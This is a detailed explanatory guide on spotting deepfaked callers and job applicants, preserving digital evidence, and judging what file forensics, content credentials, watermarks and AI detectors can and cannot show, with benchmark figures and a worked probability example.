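Taylor had dealt with his editors by email, and in 2020 a request for a video call might have stopped him. Microsoft has recommended that employers use video calls to confirm a worker's identity, but a video call is no longer enough on its own.

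The easiest check is to end the call and phone the supposed caller on a previously known number. If the real finance chief answers and knows nothing about any transfers, the caller was an impostor, however convincing the video looked. The Arup employee discovered the fraud in much the same way, but only after he had sent the money. The Hong Kong government advises people to phone any relative or friend who asks for money in a video or audio recording.

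Calling back on a known number establishes whether the person who controls that number endorses the request. The check fails if the caller supplied the number or a criminal has taken over the line. Asking on Telegram whether the invitation was genuine would not have protected FaceStealer's targets, because the hackers would have answered. Phoning the friend would probably have worked, since the hackers had taken over the friend's messaging account but not the phone line.

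An employer has no trusted phone number for an applicant it has never met. The FBI (2025) advises companies to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the employers and universities. This would expose an invented history like Taylor's, but not a worker who has stolen a real engineer's identity, because the university would truthfully confirm the engineer's degree.

People who know each other can also agree on a secret phrase in advance and ask for it when a call seems odd. The right answer shows only that the caller knows the phrase, so the test's reliability depends on how well everyone has kept it secret. If someone on a finance team types the phrase into the team's chat as a reminder, anyone who breaks into one member's account can find it and pass the test.

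Questions about shared experience have the same weakness. The Hong Kong government suggests using the content of the conversation to test a caller, but the FaceStealer hackers read their victims' old messages and could have answered many such questions. A phrase that colleagues agree on face to face and replace after each use is much safer, though a junior employee may still give way to a caller who poses as the boss and says he has forgotten it.

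### Requests that strain a fake

The FBI and the Hong Kong government give no success rates for this advice. But researchers have measured how well people and software spot a generated face or voice when the caller has to do something awkward.

The Hong Kong government suggests asking the caller to turn their head up, down, left and right, and the FBI suggests asking them to wave a hand in front of their face. People in a recorded meeting won't react to either request. Live face-swap software can follow the caller's movements, but it has to find and redraw the face in every frame, which is harder when a hand covers the mouth or the head turns until one eye disappears. The face may then smear or slip. The FBI also suggests checking job applicants' claimed location by asking them to point the camera out of a window and answer questions about where they are. This could expose a worker in China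 who says he lives in Nashville.

Govind Mittal, Chinmay Hegde and Nasir Memon tested physical requests of this kind in *Gotcha* (2024). They recorded people performing eight tasks on camera and compared the genuine footage with deepfakes of it. Human judges achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 88.6%, and an automated system achieved 80.1%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing would score 50%.

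In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal and colleagues later tried using spoken tasks to detect voice clones. On a deliberately difficult set of clips, human listeners were right 72.6% of the time and software 87.7%. The listeners knew they were looking for fakes, unlike an employee taking orders from a superior. Face-swapping and voice-cloning software has also improved since the tests, so the scores are probably too optimistic for today's calls.

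If a caller waves a hand and the picture shows no fault, that is only weak evidence that the face is real. A face that slides off the head is much stronger evidence of a fake, though a poor connection or an artificial background can also distort an honest caller's picture. The request should come without warning and the caller should respond at once, because the false Jon Bon Jovi needed only minutes to produce videos that followed Leslie Pickett's instructions.

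Conversation exposes a recording more reliably than a live face swap, because the person operating the swap can hear and answer questions. A paid stand-in will pass all the physical tests, because there is no generated face to disrupt.

### Documents and proof of a live face

Banks and some employers leave identity checks to software. The applicant photographs an identity document and then looks into a camera. The software examines the document for signs of forgery and compares its portrait with the face. A liveness check then tests whether the face belongs to a living person in front of the camera. If the software is right, an applicant who passes every stage is a live person who resembles the portrait on a document that looks genuine.

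Attackers can target the camera stage in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone holds a fake up to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask, or a screen playing a video. The camera records the object along with the face, so software can look for glare, flatness or the edge of a mask. In an injection attack, false video enters the software in place of the camera's signal. There is no physical object to detect, so the check must also establish that the video came from a real camera on the applicant's device.

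In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of how well 82 programs from 45 developers detected presentation attacks. Some developers' programs could catch two or three types of fake, but none caught them all. The tests did not cover injection attacks.

Otto reports that CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted the October 2026 investigation, found that since May, North Korean workers had been disguising a video capture card, a device that feeds outside video into a computer, as a webcam. They had also reused the same disguised device across several jobs. The disguise is good evidence that someone wanted to hide where the video came from, but it does not prove that the video was a deepfake.

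Remote checks have already failed. Hong Kong police arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans involving HK$200,000. North Korean workers who put their own faces into stolen documents can pass such a check without a live face swap if the forgery is good enough. Comparing the portrait on the document with the one the issuing government holds would expose them, but many companies cannot do that. The FBI recommends passports, multiple forms of identification, live verification, and E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new employee's details with government records. It says only that these measures "can raise friction".

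### Meeting in person

Face swaps don't work in person, where an employer can handle the applicant's identity document, compare its portrait with their face, and take fingerprints. In 2025 the FBI advised companies to require drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible. By October 2026 it was reporting that North Korean workers paid Americans to complete urine tests and submit fingerprints for them. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly, adds that stand-ins sometimes meet employers face to face to win their trust.

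The same governments still recommend in-person interviews, with good reason. A stand-in has to be paid and has to travel, and the police can question that person later. But the interview shows only that a particular person presented a particular document on one day. The employer still needs to know whether the same person logs in to work the following week.

For that reason the FBI advised companies in 2025 to capture images of people at interviews and compare them with the faces at later meetings. In 2026 it recommended checks throughout employment, an approach it calls "identity in depth". A company might notice remote-control hardware on a laptop, frequent changes of bank account, and a worker whose face differs from the one at the interview. The first two can have innocent explanations, and the bureau warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees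 and rejecting qualified applicants. It therefore advises companies to combine weak signals and treat them as grounds for a closer look. In Knoot's case, someone visiting the Nashville address could have found the laptop but could not have found Andrew M. there.

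## Preserving the evidence and tracing a file to its source

Once someone suspects that a suitor, colleague or job applicant is fake, the evidence may not last long. The person behind the persona can delete messages and close accounts, the platform may take the profile down, and phone companies and websites delete their logs after a while.

### What to secure first

Maria's angry parting message to the false crown prince of Dubai was understandable, but a message like that warns the operator to delete everything. Reporting the profile can do similar damage. Platforms tend to remove content that breaks their terms, as SWGDE's *Best Practices for Acquiring Online Content* (2024) points out, so a victim who reports a profile before copying it may lose the evidence. SWGDE is the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an American body that writes guidance for forensic examiners. It gives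 priority to whatever will vanish soonest. For a victim of fraud, a sensible order is:

1. **Recent payments.** The bank may still be able to stop or recall a transfer, so the victim should phone it first. They should keep the receipt and copy any cryptocurrency address as text, because one mistyped character makes it useless for tracing.
2. **Live calls, disappearing messages and profiles.** The operator controls these and can remove them within seconds.
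3. **Original files and the device that received them.** The victim should not delete the conversation, reset the phone or trade it in.
4. **The platform's own records.** These include login times and IP addresses, which the victim cannot see.
5. **Call and bank records.** The companies that hold these usually keep them for longer, and the operator cannot delete them.

Merely viewing a suspect's profile from a police network may reveal the inquiry, because websites log visitors' IP addresses. Sites can also show different content depending on the visitor's location and browser.

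The *Berkeley Protocol*, the United Nations human rights office's guide to investigating with public online material, sets minimum requirements for capturing material that may go to court. It says investigators should save the full web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the whole page. The address matters because hundreds of accounts may use the same name and photograph. The protocol also recommends saving pictures and videos as separate files, along with the accompanying comments and user details, and recording who made the capture and when.

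SWGDE ranks screenshots as the least sound method of preserving evidence. A screenshot contains only what was visible, and anyone with an image editor can change the words in it. Some platforms let software request the underlying data, including details that never appear on the page. For a live video call, however, a screen recording may be the only evidence, and some American states require everyone's consent to record a call.

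The platform's records can confirm that a capture is accurate. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), a provider must preserve its existing records for 90 days when a government agency asks, and the agency can renew the request for another 90 days. The provider does not hand anything over at this stage. Investigators can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena but generally need a warrant to read messages.

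Victims and their lawyers cannot use that section. They can ask the platform in writing to keep the records and, if they sue, subpoena the account details, though even complete account records may not show who was typing. Federal law bars the provider from giving private litigants the contents of messages, so in a civil case the victim's own copy of the conversation may be the only one available.

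### Hashing and the chain of custody

A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same contents always produce the same hash, and any change produces a different one. With the common SHA-256 method, the word "hello" gives a hash of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single bit, the smallest unit of data, and the new hash begins 185f8db3. An examiner can hash a video on the day it arrives and again before trial, and if the hashes match, show that nothing in it has changed.

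A stored hash can reveal changes to a video only if nobody can tamper with the hash itself. Someone with access to both the video and the hash could edit the video and replace the old hash with a new one. In *Digital Evidence Preservation*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) therefore recommend keeping the hash beyond the control of the people who handle the evidence. Emailing it to someone outside the team is enough. They prefer newer methods such as SHA-256 because a forger can prepare two different files that share a hash under the older MD5 and SHA-1.

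A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, since a failing disk can change a single bit in an hour-long video without any visible effect. Checking a second copy usually resolves the question. The examiner can also hash a file in blocks, so that a fault casts doubt on only part of it.

The chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024) gives the example of a video emailed to an agency. The recipient downloads it to a secure server, which logs the time, filename and hash, and then signs the log. A technician makes a working copy, checks that its hash matches, and produces thirteen enhanced stills from it. The stills get their own hashes and log entries.

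All of these steps happen after the email arrives, so the log cannot show what the sender did with the video beforehand. That earlier period matters most if the video may be a deepfake. If a forger handed over a fabricated video, the agency could still keep a perfect chain of custody for it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* makes the same point about hashes, which can prove that two files are identical but not that the scene they show is genuine.

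A less obvious risk is that evidence can be lost in storage. Court cases can take years, but according to Guttman and colleagues, solid-state drives, the type of memory found in phones and many laptops, store data dependably for less than a year without power. A victim who puts the phone in a drawer until the trial may find that the data has decayed. The *Berkeley Protocol* repeats the usual advice of information technology experts to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in another place.

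### What a video loses when someone copies it

A video file's outer format, called a container, holds the picture, the sound and descriptive data. The picture is almost always compressed, which saves space by discarding fine detail within each frame and reusing parts of neighbouring frames. Each time a program compresses the video again, more detail is permanently lost, according to SWGDE's *Technical Overview of Digital Video Files* (2026).

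| How the copy was made | Picture and sound | Descriptive data in the file | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy to a drive | Unchanged | Unchanged | Same |
| Sent through an app that compresses video | Compressed again | Mostly removed or replaced | Different |
| Exported from an editing program | Usually compressed again | Rewritten by the program | Different |
| Screen recording | New recording of the display | Describes the screen recording | Different |
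| Filmed from a screen with a second phone | New recording of the screen and its surroundings | Describes the second phone | Different |

The lost detail includes much of what an examiner would use to tell a camera recording from a generated one. An honest victim's file can also look like a forger's, because either may be a small, recompressed video with no trace of a camera. The victim should therefore keep the version they received and note how it reached them, even if a sharper copy turns up later.

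Many security cameras save video in the manufacturer's own format and can also export it in a common one, which often contains much less data. Guttman and colleagues recommend collecting both versions.

### Metadata and file structure

Metadata is the descriptive data stored with a recording, such as the date, the camera model, the location and the software that last saved the file. Metadata that agrees with a witness's account supports that account only slightly, because free programs can rewrite every field. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* warns examiners never to rely on metadata alone.

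Missing metadata is even weaker evidence. USLAW's *From DVR to Discovery* explains that ordinary copying can remove or alter the creation date, camera model and coordinates. Metadata is also easy to misread. Many phones store a video's time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a recording made on Tuesday evening in New York may carry Wednesday's date.

File structure is harder to fake. An MP4 video consists of labelled blocks, and each camera or editing program tends to write them in its own order with its own settings. The examiner records test videos on the same model of phone that is said to have recorded the disputed file, running the same software, and compares their structure with that of the file. A match suggests that the phone's camera app saved the file and no editor has saved it since. A mismatch shows that some other program saved the file, which could be an editor or just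 a messaging app.

Examiners also compare a file's structure with databases of known structures, but no database covers every device. Forensic Focus' *How To Check Video Integrity By Detecting Double Encoding With VPF Analysis* notes that when there is no match, the examiner cannot tell whether the file was altered or the database lacks that camera. Finding the video on the witness's phone does not prove it is unaltered, because someone could edit it elsewhere and copy it back. SWGDE advises comparing the structure even in that case.

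### Traces of the camera sensor

No two pixels on a camera's sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. The differences are too small to see, but they stay the same from one picture to the next and form a pattern called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). In a common model, a recorded frame is

I = I₀ + I₀K + N

where I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have produced, K is the fixed error of each pixel, and N is all other noise. To estimate K, the examiner takes many frames from the suspected camera, runs each through a filter that removes noise, and subtracts the cleaned frame from the original. Averaging the remainders cancels most of the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. The examiner then measures how closely this pattern correlates with the noise in the disputed file.

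A close match links the file to a camera. The same method can expose a face swap if the noise pattern appears everywhere except on the face, which software has redrawn. But SWGDE warns that the noise in a video often reflects the compression method, and possibly the camera model, rather than one particular device. It recommends testing another device of the same model. If that device matches just as well, the result cannot show which of the two made the recording.

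Failure to find a camera's sensor noise pattern in a file does not rule that camera out, since darkness, low resolution and recompression can all hide the pattern. A forger with enough pictures from someone's camera can also estimate its pattern and add it to a fake. A simpler trick is to film a deepfake playing on a good screen. The new file is a genuine camera recording with the right metadata, structure and sensor noise, so the examiner has to look for signs of the screen.

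### Signed content credentials

Content credentials are a signed record of a file's history. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or program that supports the standard records where the content came from and what edits it made. It adds a hash of the content and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check that the hash still matches the content and that the key belongs to a signer on a trusted list.

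If both checks succeed, the content has not changed since it was signed, and the record came from someone with access to that key. This is good evidence of the file's history, but not that the scene is true. The signature will be valid even if an actor sits in front of a signing camera and claims to be Arup's finance chief, or if someone uses the camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen. Some AI generators also sign their output, so a valid credential can prove that a picture is artificial. The signer is usually the company that made the camera or program, so its name does not identify the user.

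*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) explains that a screen capture or an upload to a social platform can remove a file's credentials, as can anyone who deliberately deletes the metadata. Most genuine recordings never had credentials, so their absence is no reason to suspect a file. A failed check shows that something changed after signing, but the change could be as innocent as cropping the picture in an older program.

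Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, so attackers try to steal the key or trick a device into using it. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign an image from elsewhere if the user combined it with a new exposure. An examiner should therefore check whether the certificate was valid when the file was signed and whether the issuer has since revoked it.

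### Watermarks from AI generators

An AI generator can also hide a signal in the picture or sound itself, so deleting the metadata will not remove it. One method, Tree-Ring, places a circular pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The detector runs the process backwards from the finished picture to the starting noise and looks for the rings. Another method, Stable Signature, trains the last stage of the generator to put the same code into everything it produces.

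Finding such a watermark is strong evidence that the generator was involved, if the detector rarely gives false alarms, but it doesn't show that the whole picture is invented. If someone uses an AI editor to remove a passer-by from a genuine photograph, the result may carry the same watermark as a fully generated picture. A person caught in a genuine photograph could exploit this by running it through the editor and citing the watermark as proof that it is fake.

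The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a file is genuine. A company's detector usually looks only for that company's mark, many generators add none, and people who run an open model on their own computer can often switch the marking off. An attacker can also remove a mark, for example by adding noise to the picture and having another model clean it up, which redraws the fine detail that held the mark. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite research in which attacks cut detection to below 50% for Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and a third leading method.

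### How widely files are marked, and what the law requires

Makers of AI generators and cameras now commonly mark the files their products create, but platforms have been slower to preserve or display the marks. OpenAI has attached credentials to its generated images since 2024, and Google embeds its SynthID watermark in the output of its generators. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. But when The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it was not real.

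Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. A late amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

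The amendment gave generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to the software company Usercentrics. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to label content published before the duties began, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. The exceptions are narrow. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that the one for internal technical material no longer applies once the material reaches a client or the public.

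California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation, and offer the public a free tool for checking whether content came from their generators. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. From January 1, 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer hidden disclosures on new devices.

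These laws help an investigator only when the operator has used a generator that complies. Someone running a romance fraud will not label the deepfakes, and may choose an open model with no watermark. Even a mark that meets the law may not survive changes to the file. Article 50 does not specify a technology, and Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that a mark should pass if software can still find it in 70% of files after six common alterations, which would let a generator comply even if the mark were unreadable in 30% of its altered files.

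### A file that conflicts with the account given of it

Suppose a tenant in Chicago says that she filmed her landlord threatening her at 8 p.m. on March 3, 2026, and that her lawyer has the file exactly as her phone saved it. The landlord says the video is a deepfake. An examiner compares the file with her account and with test videos from her phone.

| Detail | What her account would lead the examiner to expect | What is in the file |
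|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 p.m. on March 3 | 02:00 on March 4, UTC |
| Camera | Make and model of her phone | Nothing |
| Picture size | 3840 × 2160 pixels | 1280 × 720 pixels |
| Software | The phone's camera app | FFmpeg, a free conversion program |

The two times are the same, because Chicago is six hours behind UTC in early March. The other details contradict her. The phone's own videos are larger, include its model name and contain no trace of FFmpeg, so some other program has processed the file.

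That disproves her claim about the file but is not evidence of AI. Many apps and websites use FFmpeg to shrink videos, so the examiner should ask for the phone and find out how the file reached the lawyer. If the full-size original is still on the phone, its structure matches the test videos, and the tenant remembers using an app to shorten the copy she sent, then the conflict has an innocent explanation. Her lawyer should then offer the original instead.

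The phone might instead contain no original, only a chat in which her brother sent her the video on March 9. She probably did not film it then, and the examiner would need the brother's phone. The landlord may still have made the threat. Conflicting metadata also counted against a video in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case in which the judge had other signs of fabrication. From the tenant's file alone, the examiner can report only that it is "inconsistent with an original", one of the conclusions SWGDE allows. The examiner would need a separate test to determine whether software generated the landlord's face or voice.

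## Testing a recording for signs of AI generation, and what the result is worth

To find out whether software generated the Chicago landlord's face or voice, an examiner has to test the picture or sound as well as the structure of the file. Every such test relies on a difference between what a camera or microphone records and what a generator produces. Developers of generators work to remove those differences, so a test that worked well two years ago may be nearly useless now.

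### What the tests look for

The simplest test is to look for things that could not have happened in front of a camera. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), analysts checked suspected deepfakes for impossible anatomy, implausible social situations and an artificial style. An extra finger, or an earring that vanishes between frames, is still good evidence of AI generation. But the test works only if generators make errors a person can see, and they make fewer each year. According to *LITE* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection, early detectors relied on odd blinking and warped faces, but as generators improved, researchers turned to software that learns its own cues. Finding no visible error is therefore weak evidence that a recording is genuine.

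Lighting and geometry allow a stricter check. In a sunlit photograph, an examiner can draw a straight line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. The lines for several objects should all meet at one point or run parallel, because the same sun casts all the shadows. The edges of windows along a flat wall should also converge on a single point. This test needs only the positions of visible things, so it can still work after heavy compression. It assumes one main light source, straight edges, and shadows sharp enough to match to objects. A face on an indoor video call may offer none of these. A face swap also keeps the real room and the operator's real body, so most of the scene will pass. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) also point out in *Can You Trust What You See?* that generators now render light and texture much more coherently.

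An examiner can check whether a speaker's lips match the sound. People close their lips to say "m", "b" or "p", so an open mouth on those sounds suggests that someone replaced the speech or the mouth. Chandra and colleagues' analysts used this as a main test of video, but they sometimes confused lip-synchronised fakes with genuine footage dubbed into another language, where the mismatch has nothing to do with AI. A delay between picture and sound can also cause a mismatch. A good match proves even less, as the false crown prince's video calls showed. Software that animates a face from a soundtrack is designed to produce a match. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of animating faces. Detectors did worst on a method driven by sound, with 80.4% accuracy against 95.7% for one driven by images.

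If the recording supposedly shows a well-known person, the examiner can measure how that person's head, eyebrows and mouth move together in hours of genuine video, then check whether the disputed clip fits the pattern. This can expose a face swap, which shows that person's face making the swindler's movements. It works less well if the forger changed only the mouth in genuine footage, because the head movements are then authentic. Newer generators can also copy movements from a reference video. The method depends on people moving in much the same way everywhere, though a finance chief may behave differently on a stage and on a call from home. It can't be used on an invented person, who has no genuine footage. Voice comparison is also limited, because a voice clone imitates the features that would identify the speaker.

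Other traces are invisible. Many generators build a small picture and enlarge it in steps, which leaves faint regularities between neighbouring pixels. The Fourier transform separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns, and the regularities tend to show up among the fine ones. The test works only if they survive in the copy being tested, but compression discards fine detail first. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a genuine video frame with a generated one before and after 20 rounds of simulated social media compression. The fine noise in the two frames differed before compression but was almost indistinguishable afterwards. A new generator may also leave a pattern that nobody has catalogued yet.

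A trained detector combines such cues automatically. Developers train a program on thousands of files labelled real or fake until it can separate them. They don't specify which features it should use, so it may rely on irrelevant ones. Liu, Luan and colleagues note that in some collections the fake and genuine videos had different frame rates or compression formats, so a detector could score well using those differences alone. The method also depends on the disputed file resembling the training files. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that speech detectors performed thirty times worse when tested on voice generators absent from the training data.

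### People and AI models on photographs of damaged goods

Tan and colleagues tested the kind of pictures people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. They collected 200 genuine photographs, 20 in each of ten categories such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and left out anything that looked like a studio shot. A language model, GPT-4o, described each photograph and wrote instructions for recreating it. Six image generators each made one picture from every set of instructions. The resulting 1,200 fakes and the 200 originals make up the dataset SLED-1400, short for Synthetic Legal Evidence Detection.

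The researchers recruited 136 adults without forensic training. Each judged 20 pictures, half of them fake, knowing that some might be AI-generated. Participants could not zoom in, and they answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time. Four general-purpose AI models that accept images answered the same questions about all 1,400 pictures. The table leaves out the "unsure" answers.

| Judge | Genuine photographs accepted | Fakes caught, all generators | Fakes caught, Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Fakes caught, Qwen-Image-Plus |
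|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 65.4% | 48.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 7.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32.2% | 1.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 32.4% | 1.0% | 95.0% |

People were right 64.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On the two most convincing generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, they did no better than guessing. The kind of mistake they made depended on the subject. They rejected 51.3% of genuine receipts, often because of creases, warping or crooked text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper. With damaged electronics, they accepted 43.1% of the fakes. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on the hard pictures.

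The models never labelled a genuine photograph fake, but they labelled most of the good forgeries real. GPT-5.1's explanations for 96% of its "real" verdicts used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible faults. One fake showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models labelled it real with high confidence, but a participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food that way.

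The confidence ratings were also misleading. People's accuracy rose from about 30% at the second-lowest confidence level to 82% at the highest, but GPT-5.1's fell from 65% at level 5 to 29% at level 7, the top of the scale. Still, the models could distinguish fakes from genuine pictures better than their verdicts suggest. When the researchers combined each verdict with its confidence rating to rank the pictures by how likely they were to be fake, Gemini-3-Flash ranked a fake above a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Its threshold for calling a picture fake was evidently very high.

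Three specialised image detectors did worse than either group. The best detected 9.2% of the 1,200 fakes, and another, UnivFD, detected none.

The models' perfect record on genuine photographs may overstate their ability, because the originals came from public datasets and web searches and the models could have seen some of them in training. The fakes may also have been easier to catch than a forger's, since each generator had one attempt at each picture, whereas a forger can make fifty and submit the best. Unlike a judge in court, the participants had no testimony or other evidence. SLED-1400 contains no video or voices and does not test generated faces, so its percentages do not carry over to personas. But the choice of generator greatly affected every result except those of the three specialised detectors, which failed on nearly everything, and an investigator seldom knows which generator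 a forger used.

### Detectors on video and speech from social media

Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early large test of detectors on suspected deepfakes already in circulation. Chandra and colleagues gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, many of them journalists using TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Freely available detectors that had been almost perfect on older collections did little better than chance. Their AUC, the measure used in the *Gotcha* tests, fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The best commercial products did better, with 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images.

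The audio figure is probably too high because the labelling favours commercial detectors. When the analysts could not settle a clip from its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. The researchers also estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy, based on how often their labellers agreed, but two labellers can agree and both be wrong.

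The errors followed patterns that a forger can exploit. Background music cut the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 percentage points, even after the researchers had retrained them on part of the collection, and made them miss many more fakes. Video detectors struggled when only some of the faces in a clip were fake.

A year later, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and genuine items that people had called fake. Reality Defender, a commercial product, classified 93.5% of the images correctly. On video, the best of the three commercial products classified 77.3% correctly. About 81.5% of the videos were fake, so a program that labelled every video fake would have been more accurate than all three. Another product, Hive Moderation, labelled 66% of the fake videos real. The paper's commentary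 wrongly describes this as a tendency to call genuine videos fake.

On video, the general-purpose model GPT-5 separated real from fake better than any commercial product, with an AUC of 85.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest the paid models may benefit from looking things up online. If so, GPT-5 may have found a fact-checker's article about some of these famous fakes, which it could not do for a private video call.

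Results from 2026 are no better. One detector was 99% accurate on a laboratory collection but 69% accurate on clips that Yang and colleagues collected from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. Subtitles, stickers and comments scrolling across the picture reduced accuracy. Another detector wrongly flagged 27.1% of untouched genuine faces, and 39.3% after a beauty filter heavily smoothed the skin. Such a detector could flag an honest person who smoothed their skin in a dating profile photograph.

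Liu, Luan and colleagues ran 18 video detectors on 10,000 clips in November 2026. They set each detector to flag no more than 1% of genuine videos, a reasonable limit when a false alarm means accusing someone of forgery. At that setting, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. The researchers made the fakes themselves and simulated reposting with compression settings measured on real platforms. They therefore did not test material that had circulated, but they could measure the effect of compression alone. WaveRep, the detector that caught the most fakes at the 1% limit, had an AUC of 0.93 before compression and was close to guessing after five rounds of compression. An examiner should therefore test the earliest copy available, even if a later one looks just as clear.

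Detectors can also flag genuine footage as generated. When the camera kept refocusing or a fast-moving object appeared skewed, the false alarm rate of the D3 detector rose by 39 percentage points. People did little better than guessing on a sample of 22 clips, and 13 AI specialists scored slightly lower than 212 undergraduates.

Some detectors tend to rate genuine videos as more suspicious than fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on nine sources of generated crisis footage and found this in 26 of the 63 pairings.

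Researchers usually measure speech detectors by the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the percentage of fakes missed equals the percentage of genuine clips wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50%. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms. Their rates ranged from 40% to 50%. One detector had an equal error rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory collection but 49.4% on this speech. Retraining it on more varied speech lowered the rate to 27.65%, so narrow training data caused much of the failure.

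Commercial audio detectors seem to be much more accurate than earlier ones. Neural Defend, a company that sells one, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on a laboratory benchmark in Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues' *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). On every collection with comparable published results, including speech from social media, it reports less than half the error rate of the best earlier detector. That could still mean many mistakes on collections where earlier detectors performed poorly. Detecting fraud during a telephone call is also difficult, because most detectors need the whole recording before they can analyse it. Research on live speech remains sparse, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026).

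Listeners have become more suspicious but no better at catching fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a 2021 study with the same game, but recognised only 64.1% of genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong attribute the drop to growing distrust of recorded speech, but some of the genuine clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so differences between the recordings may explain part of it.

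### From a flag to a probability

All these tests use files whose origin the researchers already know. An investigator whose detector has flagged a file of unknown origin wants to know how likely the file is to be fake. That depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is how common fakes are among files of that kind.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one side. It is how many times more probable the result is if the file is fake than if it is genuine. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine files. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5 = 18. To use it, the investigator starts with the odds that the file is fake, before testing, and multiplies:

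odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If 200 of 10,000 recorded job interviews (2%) are fake, the detector would flag 180 of them, along with 490 (5%) of the 9,800 genuine interviews. Only 180 of the 670 flagged recordings, or about 27%, would be fake. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying odds of 2 to 98 by 18 gives 36 to 98, or about 27%.

Now suppose that half of the 10,000 files are fake, as might be true of recordings that already look suspicious for other reasons. The same detector flags 4,500 fakes and 250 genuine files, so a flagged file has about a 95% chance of being fake.

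On files that have passed through several apps, the same detector might flag only 60% of fakes and also flag 20% of genuine files, which would reduce the likelihood ratio to 3.

| Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Share of fakes before testing | Chance a flagged file is fake | Chance an unflagged file is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 10% |
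| 60% | 20% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 33% |

The last column matters to anyone who relies on a clean result. If a file is as likely to be fake as real before testing, and it passes the weaker detector, it still has a one in three chance of being fake.

Nobody has a reliable base rate of fakes among disputed recordings, because people also call genuine ones fake. The starting odds that a recording is fake have to come from the rest of the evidence, such as whether the supposed speaker was somewhere else at the time. An examiner who knows only the recording can report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to whoever weighs the whole case.

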